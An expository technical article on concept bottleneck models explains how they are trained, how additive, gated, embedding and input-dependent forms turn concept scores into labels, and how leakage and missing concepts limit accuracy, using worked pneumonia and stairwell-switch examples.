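# Concept Bottleneck Models: Additive and Multiplicative Gating, and When a Bottleneck Costs Accuracy

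## What a concept bottleneck model is and how it is trained

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. First it estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present in the input. A concept is a property that a person can name and check, such as "fever" or "curved beak". The model then computes the label, such as a diagnosis or a species, from those estimates alone. An ordinary network instead computes the label from pixels or words through layers of numbers with no agreed meaning.

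By 2009 researchers were already using named attributes to recognise faces and animals, but networks trained end to end soon outperformed those systems, which left the impression that predicting through concepts reduces accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revisited the question with modern networks and gave the approach its name. Interest has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred papers, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images.

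### The two steps

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The function g maps an input x to concept scores, one number per concept, and the label predictor f maps those scores to the label. Most of g is an encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of features. A small final layer turns the features into concept scores. Almost any existing network can be adapted this way. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept's annotation. The model needs the annotations only in training, because afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

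Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee x-rays, with ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, as the concepts. The other used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which most researchers use 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. CUB began with 312 concepts, but the crowdworkers who annotated them often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and dropped the rare concepts. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, including one whose wings are out of view.

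An example with made-up numbers shows both steps. Suppose the input is a doctor's note, the label is pneumonia, and the concepts are fever, cough and crackles (a sound in the lungs). In the first step, g computes raw values of 2.2, 1.4 and −1.4 from the note. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts each raw value z to a score between 0 and 1, giving 0.9 for fever, 0.8 for cough and 0.2 for crackles.

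For the second, let f be a weighted sum with weights of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 and a constant of −3.0:

logit = (1.0 × 0.9) + (1.5 × 0.8) + (3.0 × 0.2) − 3.0 = −0.3

A logit is the raw score for a label before the model turns it into a probability. The same logistic function turns −0.3 into 0.43, so the model estimates a 43% chance of pneumonia. A weighted sum is by far the most common choice for f. Koh and colleagues used one for the birds, but they used a small three-layer network for the knees.

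### Hard and soft scores

The 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 are soft scores, which express how likely each finding is. Hard scores are 0 or 1. One way to get them is to round soft scores at a threshold, as *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes, but this can give an unlikely finding the same score as an impossible one. After rounding, the patient has fever 1, cough 1 and crackles 0, which lowers the logit to −0.5 and the chance of pneumonia to 38%.

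Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the uncertainty in a different way. Their label predictor accepts only 0s and 1s, but the model averages the predictor's output over the possible combinations of findings, weighted by probability. The pneumonia example has eight combinations, and if the findings are independent given the note, the average is 42%, almost the same as with soft scores.

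Most published models use soft scores. Some skip the squeezing step and pass the raw values (2.2, 1.4 and −1.4 here) to the label predictor, as Koh and colleagues did for two of their three bird models. The choice between hard and soft scores matters mainly because of leakage, which is information about the label that the concept scores carry beyond what the concepts mean. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, a network scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for every cat and "tail" slightly above "fur" for every dog, so the label predictor can tell cats from dogs using two concepts that the animals share.

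### Three ways to train it

Each training example consists of an input, its concept annotations and its label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting g and f to these examples.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The first part, g, learns to predict the annotated concepts from the input, while f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. Only at test time does f receive g's predictions. In the pneumonia example, f was trained only on 0s and 1s but now receives a 0.2 for crackles. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as a drawback of independent training, which tends to be the less accurate scheme.

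Sequential training removes the mismatch. It still fits g without using the label, but then holds g fixed and fits f to the scores that g actually produces. If g tends to score crackles too low, f can compensate by giving them a larger weight.

Joint training gives the label that influence. It fits both parts at once by minimising a single loss:

total loss = Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ m(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

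Here i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. The term ℓ penalises a wrong label, m penalises a wrong concept score, and λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. At λ = 0 the concept term vanishes, and the model is an ordinary network with one narrow layer whose units need not correspond to any concept. As λ grows without limit, the concept term dominates and the result approaches sequential training. At values in between, training can move a concept score away from its annotation wherever this reduces the label loss by more than it increases the weighted concept loss.

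Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy (how often the final labels are right) among those that kept concept accuracy (how often the predicted concepts are right) high on held-out data. This was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The birds' loss is summed over 112 concepts, so a λ of 0.01 still gives the average concept error a weight of about 1.1. On the knees, 0.01 was too small. The concept scores drifted so far from the findings that replacing them with the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

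Knab and colleagues find all three training schemes in current use and describe a trade-off among them. Joint training lets the two halves of the model adapt to each other but causes more leakage. Sequential training reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. Independent training suits later corrections best, because f has learned from the same kind of values that a person would type in. However, it may need concept annotations for both halves of the model, which are expensive.

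### Why people want a concept layer

A concept layer lets users inspect and correct the concept scores behind a prediction. In the pneumonia example, a doctor who doubts the 43% can look at the scores and see that the model has more or less ruled out crackles. The doctor can then intervene, which means replacing a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputing the label. If the doctor has heard crackles and sets that score to 1, the logit rises to 2.1 and the chance of pneumonia to 89%, with no retraining. Developers can also check whether a mistake began in the concept scores or in the step from scores to label.

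Koh and colleagues tested on CUB whether the concepts could be recovered from an ordinary network after training. They used linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted on frozen features to measure what information those features hold. The probes got 9.3% of concepts wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Even a good probe would only read out the concepts, and it offers no obvious way to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

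Correcting a concept score changes the model's output, but it doesn't show that the concept causes the outcome. For example, swelling may predict arthritis, and correcting its score may improve the prediction, even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the joint.

In Koh and colleagues' simulations, where the corrections were mostly right by construction, accuracy usually rose. The evidence that real users benefit is mixed. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in all. In one, people sorted photographs of two similar sparrow species. They were right 73% of the time unaided, 79% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they could also see and change its concepts, though the last two figures do not differ significantly. In the other study, on fraudulent emails, the editable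 concepts brought no gain over the label alone. About a third of the people who could change a concept never did. Excluding them from the sparrow study raises the 83% to 86%, a significant advantage over the label alone, but the remaining participants may have been more motivated.

### Measuring the cost

Papers on concept bottleneck models often use three measures. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others. If 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, a model that always predicts "no pneumonia" is 99% accurate. Concept accuracy has the same weakness. In CUB, a typical concept is present in about one image in ten, so always answering "absent" would score around 90%.

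F1 corrects for this by taking the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of precision P (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall R (the share of actual positives that the model finds). Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label separately and takes the plain average, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a model can have a high AUROC and still have a poor F1 if its cut-off between yes and no is in the wrong place.

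Bottleneck cost is the accuracy of an unconstrained model minus the accuracy of the bottleneck model, with the same encoder and data. The unconstrained model has no concept layer, so its label predictor reads the encoder's features directly. If the unconstrained model gets 84% of test cases right and the bottleneck model gets 81%, the bottleneck cost is 3 percentage points. The cost is negative when the bottleneck model is more accurate, as it was on the knee x-rays.

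Comparing a bottleneck model with the same encoder left unconstrained comes closest to isolating the effect of the concept layer. Papers often report some other difference as the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, which can change the result a great deal. Even the matched comparison depends on the choice of control. Koh and colleagues trained three such controls on the bird task, and their joint bottleneck trailed them by 2.4 to 3.7 points. The gap was widest against a network that had used the concept annotations as a side task in training, which is arguably the fairest comparison because that network had the same information to learn from.

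A linear probe trained to predict the label from frozen features is a reference that takes less compute to train. The comparison is fair if the bottleneck model also keeps its encoder frozen, as many recent models built on large pretrained encoders do. If only the bottleneck model's encoder has been retrained, that gives it an advantage unrelated to concepts, and the comparison will understate how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

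Comparing a bottleneck with the best published system overstates the accuracy lost to the concept layer, because the gap also includes every difference in encoder, pretraining and tuning. A high reference figure within one paper can have a similar effect. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares its CUB models with a "black-box" accuracy of 91.9%, some nine points above what Koh and colleagues' unconstrained model achieved on the same bird dataset. A joint bottleneck with soft scores reached 70.8%, 21 points below the black-box figure. Training the same model for ten times as many passes through the data raised its accuracy to 79.5% and cut the gap to 12 points. The gap would have been 3 points if measured against Koh and colleagues' unconstrained model.

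The bottleneck's reported accuracy is no more consistent across papers. For an independently trained bottleneck on CUB, Koh and colleagues report 76.0%, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 70.4%, and Galliamov and colleagues list 63.9% for the version with soft scores. These results span 12 points for nominally the same model on the same dataset, which is more than many of the gains that papers report for new methods. Subtracting one paper's bottleneck accuracy from another paper's unconstrained model accuracy is therefore close to meaningless.

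When careful measurement shows that a bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy, there are two possible explanations. The concepts may cover everything in the input that matters for the label, or the scores may carry information that the concepts do not, which is called leakage. Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is acceptable as long as corrections to the concepts still work, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to them will often be too inaccurate to use.

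## How additive and multiplicative forms turn concepts into a prediction

The calculation that turns concept scores into a label partly determines how much accuracy a bottleneck loses and how information can bypass the concepts. The usual additive form multiplies each score by a fixed weight and sums the results. Newer models also multiply concept features by quantities that change with the input. Papers use "multiplicative" for at least four different calculations and "additive" for two different designs, so formulas distinguish the models more reliably than these terms do.

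### The additive form

With k concepts and any number of labels, an additive bottleneck computes

logits = W c + b

Here c is the list of k concept scores, W is a grid of weights with one row per label and one column per concept, and b holds one constant per label. The width of a bottleneck is the number of values that reach the label predictor. In this form the width is k, so the bird model of Koh and colleagues has a width of 112.

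In an additive model, a concept's contribution to a logit is its weight times its score. In the pneumonia example, fever contributes 0.9, and correcting the crackles score from 0.2 to 1 adds 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4, whether or not the patient has a fever. Because the other concepts don't affect this contribution, people can read the model one concept at a time.

The independence holds for logits but not for probabilities. Adding the same 2.4 to the logit raises one patient's probability from 43% to 89% and another's from 95% to 99.5%. When labels are mutually exclusive, as with 200 bird species, each species' probability also depends on every other species' logit. A concept with the same weight for all 200 species would add the same amount to every logit and change no probability.

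*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why people can interpret a linear model. Its inputs correspond to things someone has observed, each weight shows the direction and size of an effect, and summing keeps the effects separate. A concept bottleneck meets the first condition only partly, because a network estimates the concept scores and may get them wrong.

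The scores don't have to be probabilities. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from an already trained network. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and find the direction in the network's feature space that best separates the two groups. An image's score is how far its features lie along that direction, and it can be negative. The label is still a weighted sum of these scores, with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero so that a person has fewer terms to check.

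A bottleneck can also be non-additive. When the label predictor has hidden layers, as the one for the knee x-rays does, the effect of one finding can depend on the others, so no single weight measures that effect.

### What a weighted sum cannot compute

Suppose a stairwell lamp has one switch at the bottom of the stairs and another at the top, and is lit when exactly one switch is up. This rule is called exclusive-or (XOR). A model is given a photograph that shows both switches but not the lamp. Its concepts are "lower switch up" (c₁) and "upper switch up" (c₂), and its label is "lamp lit", which it predicts when the logit is above zero.

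| c₁ | c₂ | Lamp lit? | c₁ + c₂ − 0.5 | c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |

The weighted sum in the fourth column gets three cases right, and no other choice of weights does better. For a logit of w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b to be right in all four cases, b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be negative, and w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. The two negative quantities add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two positive ones, so this sum would have to be both negative and positive.

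Including the product c₁c₂ solves the problem but makes the model harder to read. Raising the lower switch now changes the logit by 1 − 2c₂, which is +1 when the upper switch is down and −1 when it is up, so the lower switch has no single weight. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) treats this as a middle case. Inputs to a linear layer don't interact, while a layer built on products has a sum of pairwise interactions, which a person can study one pair at a time. Studying them all could take a long time, since 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs.

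A designer who knew the rule could instead add a third concept, "switches in different positions", and keep the weighted sum. Some models achieve the same result with unnamed features. Debot and Marra (2025) give an XOR example in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, using a model with a side channel, which carries non-concept features to the label predictor alongside the concepts. Two units in the side channel can encode "first concept but not the second" and "second but not the first", and a weighted sum of those units gives the correct label in every case.

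The two concepts already determine the answer here, so the side channel only makes up for a label predictor that is too simple. A bottleneck can therefore lose accuracy even with a complete concept list, and recovering that accuracy with a side channel does not prove that the list was incomplete.

### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a vector in place of a single number. From the encoder's features, the model computes two vectors of m numbers for each concept i. One, cᵢ⁺, stands for the concept being present, and the other, cᵢ⁻, for its being absent. A scoring layer that all the concepts share then computes a probability pᵢ from the two vectors, and the model uses this probability to mix them:

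ĉᵢ = pᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) cᵢ⁻

The model joins the k mixed vectors, each with m numbers, into one vector of length k × m and passes it to a label predictor, which is again a weighted sum. In one of the bird experiments, 28 concepts with 16 numbers each gave a vector of length 448.

To correct a concept, a person changes pᵢ. If the model estimates 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, setting pᵢ to 1 replaces the mixture 0.1cᵢ⁺ + 0.9cᵢ⁻ with cᵢ⁺ alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the model for such corrections by randomly replacing each pᵢ with the concept's true value a quarter of the time during training. When a value is replaced, the label error adjusts only the vector for the concept's true state.

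The product in the mixing formula adds power beyond the additive form only when the vectors cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ vary with the input. If they were the same for every input, the label predictor's sum would reduce to a constant plus a fixed multiple of each pᵢ, which is the additive form.

The stairwell shows what that allows. Let each vector for the lower switch hold two numbers. The second number records the lower switch's own position, so that the scoring layer can compute p₁. The first number is about the *upper* switch: in c₁⁺ it is 1 when the upper switch is down, and in c₁⁻ it is 1 when the upper switch is up. After mixing, the first number is

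p₁(1 − c₂) + (1 − p₁)c₂

This equals 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match. The label predictor can get all four cases right by giving it a weight of 1, giving every other input a weight of 0, and adding a constant of −0.5.

Correcting p₁ in this model flips the predicted label, as it should, but correcting p₂ has no effect. The label predictor gets its information about the upper switch from the lower switch's vectors, which correcting p₂ doesn't change. Training might not reach this solution, but the mixing formula allows it.

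Researchers disagree about whether such a model still predicts through its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information flows through them, since the concept annotations supervise the whole embedding. Debot and Marra classify the vectors as a side channel and count only the probabilities as concepts. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, likewise describe concept embeddings as gaining accuracy by leaking extra information from the input. The stairwell example supports the critics. The annotations constrain p₁ and whatever in the vectors determines it, but the other numbers can still carry anything that helps predict the label.

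### Gates

A multiplicative gate is a learned factor, usually between 0 and 1, that scales a feature before it reaches the label predictor. The logistic function keeps the factor in that range. Some models compute their gates from the encoder's features:

z = g(x) ⊙ v(x), logits = W z + b

Here v(x) is a vector of concept-related features, g(x) is a vector of gates of the same length, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The width is the length of v. *SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) describes a system for coding hospital diagnoses that has a width of 768 and computes the concept scores it displays on a separate branch. In this kind of model, an entry of v need not belong to any single concept, so closing one gate is not the same as switching off a concept such as "fever".

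Other models put one gate on each concept channel:

c = g ⊙ c_raw

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, use this form for text. They attach small modules to several layers of a pretrained language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a module produces C raw concept values, which can be positive or negative. It then computes the gates from those same values:

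g = σ((W_g c_raw + b_g) / τ)

Here σ is the logistic function, and a smaller τ pushes the gates closer to fully open or fully shut. Because W_g combines all the channels, the gate on one concept can depend on the others, which lets concepts interact. In Ranjbar and colleagues' text classifiers, the gates add no information beyond the raw values. Their variant for predicting missing verbs computes the gates from the language model's own features, so its gates can add new information.

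The classifier averages the gated values over the tokens, giving C numbers for each chosen layer, or L × C numbers for L layers. For each label, it then averages over the layers and takes a weighted sum. A concept's contribution is the layer's share times the gated value times the label's weight, so a negative value with a negative weight counts as evidence for the label. This breakdown is exact only if the layers' shares stay fixed, but they vary somewhat because the model computes them from the concept values. Ranjbar and colleagues train without concept annotations, then use language models to help name the channels from the phrases that activate them most. Their "concepts" may therefore lack clean human meanings.

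Either kind of gate can shrink a feature almost to zero, but it can't change the feature's sign. A gate of 0.1 turns 2.0 into 0.2 and −2.0 into −0.2. This matters in the stairwell, where raising the lower switch should count for "lit" in two cases and against it in the other two.

Suppose the model has only one gated channel, with logit = w g c₁ + b, and the gate g may depend on both switches in any way. When the lower switch is down, c₁ is 0, so the logit is b wherever the upper switch is. But the lamp is lit for one position of the upper switch and dark for the other, so the model gets at most three of the four cases right. Coding "down" as −1 doesn't help, because the gated term is then never positive for one position of the lower switch and never negative for the other. Whatever the sign of b, there is still a position of the lower switch for which the model gives the same answer wherever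 the upper switch is.

Two gated channels are enough. Let the first carry c₁, with a gate that closes when the upper switch is up, and let the second carry c₂, with a gate that closes when the lower switch is up:

logit = g₁c₁ + g₂c₂ − 0.5

With gates of 0.99 when open and 0.01 when closed, the logit is 0.49 when exactly one switch is up, −0.48 when both are up and −0.5 when neither is. If the upper switch is already up, raising the lower one now reduces the logit, because it closes the gate on the upper switch's channel.

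The limit on sign applies only to the gate. If the feature it multiplies can vary freely with the input, as v(x) can, that feature may already contain the answer, and then a single channel is enough. Sved and Lu also normalise the gated vector by subtracting its average, which can make a small positive entry negative.

### Weights that depend on the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks came out two years before Koh and colleagues' paper. They keep the weighted sum but let a network choose the weights afresh for each input:

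logit = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x)

The label predictor combines k concept values with k weights for each label. In a pneumonia model of this kind, crackles might have a weight of 3.0 for most patients and 1.0 for someone with chronic lung disease. Each patient's explanation would still be a short list of terms that add up to the logit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's model learned its concepts without annotations, by compressing each input and rebuilding it. A person interprets a concept by looking at the examples that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to be diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

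A weight, unlike a gate, can be negative, so it can reverse a concept's effect directly. In the stairwell example, the weights θ₁ = 1 − 2c₂ and θ₂ = 1, with a constant of −0.5, give the right answer in all four cases.

Unrestricted weights also let the model compute any function F(x), however opaque, without relying on the concepts. If the fever score is never zero, the model can set fever's weight to F(x) divided by that score and every other weight to zero. The terms then add up to F(x), and fever appears to account for the whole prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves warn that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network.

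They therefore require the weights to be stable. Around every input x₀ there must be a neighbourhood, and a constant L, such that every x within it satisfies

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖

The weights may change only as fast as the concept values do, up to the factor L. If two neighbouring inputs have identical concept values, the right-hand side is zero, so their weights must also be identical. The stairwell weights satisfy this condition because they depend on the input only through c₂. The condition lets concepts interact while keeping other information out locally, but it does not constrain very different inputs that share the same concept values. Training also enforces it only indirectly, by penalising the model when its output responds to small changes in the input differently from how it would with fixed weights.

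De Santis and colleagues limit the freedom in another way. Their linear model learns a fixed set of M weighted sums, which they call experts, and a selector network picks one for each input. Two experts can handle the stairwell, with logits of c₂ − 0.5 when the lower switch is down and 0.5 − c₂ when it is up. A person can read all M formulas before anyone uses the model, which is impossible if a model generates new weights for each input. For fixed concept scores, a logit can take at most M different values. A larger M makes the model more flexible and lets the selector use more information from outside the concepts. De Santis and colleagues prove that, with enough linear experts, such a mixture can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

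### Two meanings of "additive"

In an additive bottleneck, the things that add up are the concepts' contributions. Some models also add a side channel to the result, and the plus sign then means something else. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer this as an option for when their concept list is too short:

logits = W c + b + r(x)

The last term, r(x), is a weighted sum of all the encoder's features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the concept part first, freeze it, and then fit r to make up for what is missing. A user can drop r later and get the plain bottleneck back, with every concept's contribution unchanged.

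Hybrid bottlenecks place extra unlabelled units next to the concept scores and feed both to the label predictor. When the label predictor is a weighted sum, this has the same algebraic form, since the units add a separate term to each logit. The main difference is in training, because if the units and the concepts are learned together, nothing stops the units from learning predictive information that the concepts could have supplied.

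A side channel can change how much the concepts matter even when it leaves their contributions intact. Suppose r adds 1.5 to the pneumonia logit, raising it from −0.3 to 1.2 and the estimated chance from 43% to 77%. The doctor then finds that the patient has no fever and sets that score to 0, which lowers the logit by 0.9 with or without the side channel. The chance drops to 23% in the plain bottleneck, but only to 57% with the side channel, so the model still predicts pneumonia. If r had also picked up the fever from the note, the fever would still count toward the prediction after the correction. Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a side channel makes it impossible to intervene on one concept in isolation.

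How well a model responds to corrections depends both on keeping the concept scores in their own units and on how the label predictor uses those units. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that hybrid bottlenecks separate the two kinds of unit cleanly but still respond poorly to corrections when trained with only the usual joint loss.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to make the side channel respond when someone corrects a concept. Their model estimates how concepts and side-channel units vary together, and uses that estimate to update the units after a correction. With one concept and one unit, a correction that raises the concept's raw value by d shifts the unit's expected value by d times their covariance, divided by the concept's variance, so the unit doesn't change if the two are uncorrelated.

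Debot and Marra distinguish between a readable calculation and readable inputs. If a single side-channel unit encodes the label and the label predictor is a weighted sum, anyone can see that the model copied the unit, but this explanation is useless because the unit has no agreed meaning. Conversely, a model may use only genuine concepts but combine them in a deep network that nobody can follow.

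### Three questions for any form

Because the names are unreliable, it helps to ask the same questions of every design:

1. What reaches the label predictor?
2. Do the displayed concept scores lie on that path?
3. Can the encoder change the label while the scores stay fixed?

The second question matters because a model can display accurate concept scores that have no effect on its answer. Koh and colleagues describe a network that predicts concepts as a side task, where editing a concept does not change the label. The table gives the answers for each form.

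| Form | What reaches the label predictor | Scores on the path? | Can the label change while the scores stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bottleneck | k scores | Yes | No |
| Additive bottleneck with a side channel | k scores and the side channel's output | Yes | Yes |
| Concept embeddings | k × m numbers | Yes, as mixing proportions | Yes |
| Gates from the encoder | One gated number per feature | Not necessarily | Yes |
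| A gate on each concept channel | C gated values per chosen layer | Yes, if the display shows the gated values | No, if it shows all of them |
| Input-dependent weights | k scores, and k weights per label | Yes | Yes, though stability limits this for similar inputs |
| A choice among M linear formulas | k scores and the chosen formula | Yes | Only by switching formula |

A "no" in the last column means that everything that affects the label passes through numbers a person can see and change. Leakage is still possible, because the encoder can store information in small differences between soft scores, as the network that distinguished cats from dogs by "fur" and "tail" did.

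## What theory says about lost information, expressive power and gradients

A bottleneck model can be less accurate than an unconstrained one because its concepts omit information needed to predict the label, because its label predictor is too simple, or because training never finds good weights. Some algebra shows how much each of these problems can reduce accuracy, and when a model can avoid them without really using its concepts.

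### The best accuracy that concepts allow

Suppose a label predictor knows the true value of every concept and nothing else. Inputs with the same concept values look identical to it, so it has to give them all the same label, and its best choice is the most common one. Its accuracy is then

best accuracy = E[ max over y of P(y | c) ]

Here P(y | c) is the share of inputs with concept values c that have label y, and E is the average over concept values, weighted by how common they are. No label predictor, however complex, can exceed this ceiling when given the true concept values.

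In an invented group of 100 patients, 36 have pneumonia, and fever is the only concept. Pneumonia is present in 30 of the 40 patients with a fever and 6 of the 60 without. Predicting pneumonia only for patients with a fever is correct for 30 + 54 = 84 patients. Adding crackles as a second concept splits the patients into four groups.

| Fever | Crackles | Patients | With pneumonia | Right at best |
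|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| yes | no | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| no | yes | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| no | no | 54 | 1 | 53 |

The ceiling is now 96%. If a model reading the full notes could diagnose all 100 patients, the short concept list causes the 4-point loss, and more training won't recover it. The loss reaches zero only when every group contains a single diagnosis. The concepts are then sufficient for the label, meaning that someone who knows them learns nothing more about the label from the note.

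When the note itself leaves some doubt, the condition for losing no accuracy is a little looser. Suppose that, given their notes, 7 of the 12 patients with a fever but no crackles certainly don't have pneumonia, and the other 5 each have a 40% chance of it. "No pneumonia" is still the best guess for all 12, so ignoring the difference between the two groups doesn't reduce accuracy, although it makes the probabilities less informative and can lower the AUROC. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the requirement for a complete concept list as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so the formula means that once you know the concepts C, also knowing the input X barely reduces uncertainty about the label Y. A value of exactly zero guarantees no loss of accuracy, but isn't necessary for it.

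Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the ceiling into a score for how well a set of concepts explains a trained model:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (the model's accuracy − chance)

With chance at 50% and a perfect model, fever alone scores 0.68, and fever with crackles scores 0.92. In practice, Yeh and colleagues estimate the best accuracy by training a small network on the concept scores, so a poor fit can make a concept list look less complete than it is. For one yes-or-no concept and two possible predictions, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives an exact formula for the main term. With the predictions h coded as +1 and −1, the term equals ½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c]| P(c). For a model that diagnoses every patient correctly, fever gives ½ + ½ (0.5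 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.84, as before.

Adding a single concept can also raise completeness from 0 to 1. Yeh and colleagues extend the stairwell puzzle to a label that is the exclusive-or of m independent coin flips. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can still guess the label correctly only half the time, so completeness stays at 0 until the last flip is included. A designer who tests concepts one at a time might therefore discard concepts that are essential in combination.

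The accuracy lost when a concept is missing also depends on how that concept relates to the listed ones. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) derive the best possible accuracy for a simplified case with normally distributed concepts and linear relationships. Their formula separates the contributions of the known concepts, their relationships with unknown concepts, and the unknown concepts alone. If a missing concept correlates with a listed one, the listed one can partly substitute for it. A missing concept can also make the listed ones change in unexpected ways. For example, a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Diving into the ocean shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

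The highest accuracy possible from concepts alone depends on which annotations are treated as true. With Koh and colleagues' majority-vote annotations for CUB, the true concept values identify the species unless two species have identical values. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which takes annotators' uncertainty into account, could get no more than 37.5% accuracy from concepts alone.

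A bottleneck model receives predicted concept scores rather than true values. Errors in the scores can lower its accuracy below the ceiling, while information that the concepts don't contain can raise it above. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore defines leakage as the number of points by which a model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling. If fever is the only concept, the ceiling is 84%, so a model that reaches 90% has 6 points of leakage. This definition can miss leakage in a model that scores below the ceiling. A model at 80% could predict many fevers wrongly and recover some of the lost accuracy through leaked information, but its measured leakage would still be zero.

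### How a concept layer can disappear

In many recent models the concept layer is a single matrix. Let h be the encoder's d features and A the matrix that turns them into k raw concept scores. With a weighted sum as the label predictor,

logits = W (A h) + b = (W A) h + b

The product W A is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the encoder's features, like the linear probe that usually serves as its unconstrained reference. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* and point out that the two matrices reduce to one even if they are trained one after the other.

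An example with two features, h₁ and h₂, shows why the concepts' names stop mattering. Suppose the best linear classifier has the logit 5h₁ + h₂, and the model computes "fever" as h₁ + h₂ and "cough" as h₁ − h₂. Weights of 3 on "fever" and 2 on "cough" recover the classifier exactly, since 3(h₁ + h₂) + 2(h₁ − h₂) = 5h₁ + h₂. The same weights would work if the two concepts were named "contract" and "inheritance".

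The remaining bottleneck is a limit on rank, the number of independent directions in feature space that a matrix responds to. W A has rank at most k. If training can choose A freely, the model can exactly represent any linear classifier of rank k or less. A classifier for L exclusive labels never needs a rank above L − 1, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Classifying 200 bird species can therefore require rank 199, so 112 concepts could be too few. With two labels, one concept is enough, so a single channel called "fever" could carry all the information the linear classifier needs.

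Usually something else has fixed A already, for example a first stage of training that never saw the labels. The label predictor can then combine only the directions that A happens to contain. If A has d independent rows it contains them all, and the loss is zero again. With fewer rows the loss shrinks gradually. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves this for a matrix A filled with random numbers. The average squared error in approximating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

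λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²  for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the features' largest variance in any direction. On average, k random directions capture a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. With 512 features and 128 random "concepts", the bound is already a quarter lower than with none. The theorem concerns errors in the logit, and accuracy can hold up better than that, because small errors often leave the top label unchanged. High accuracy with meaningless concepts, which several audits have found, is therefore what the algebra predicts for a wide linear bottleneck.

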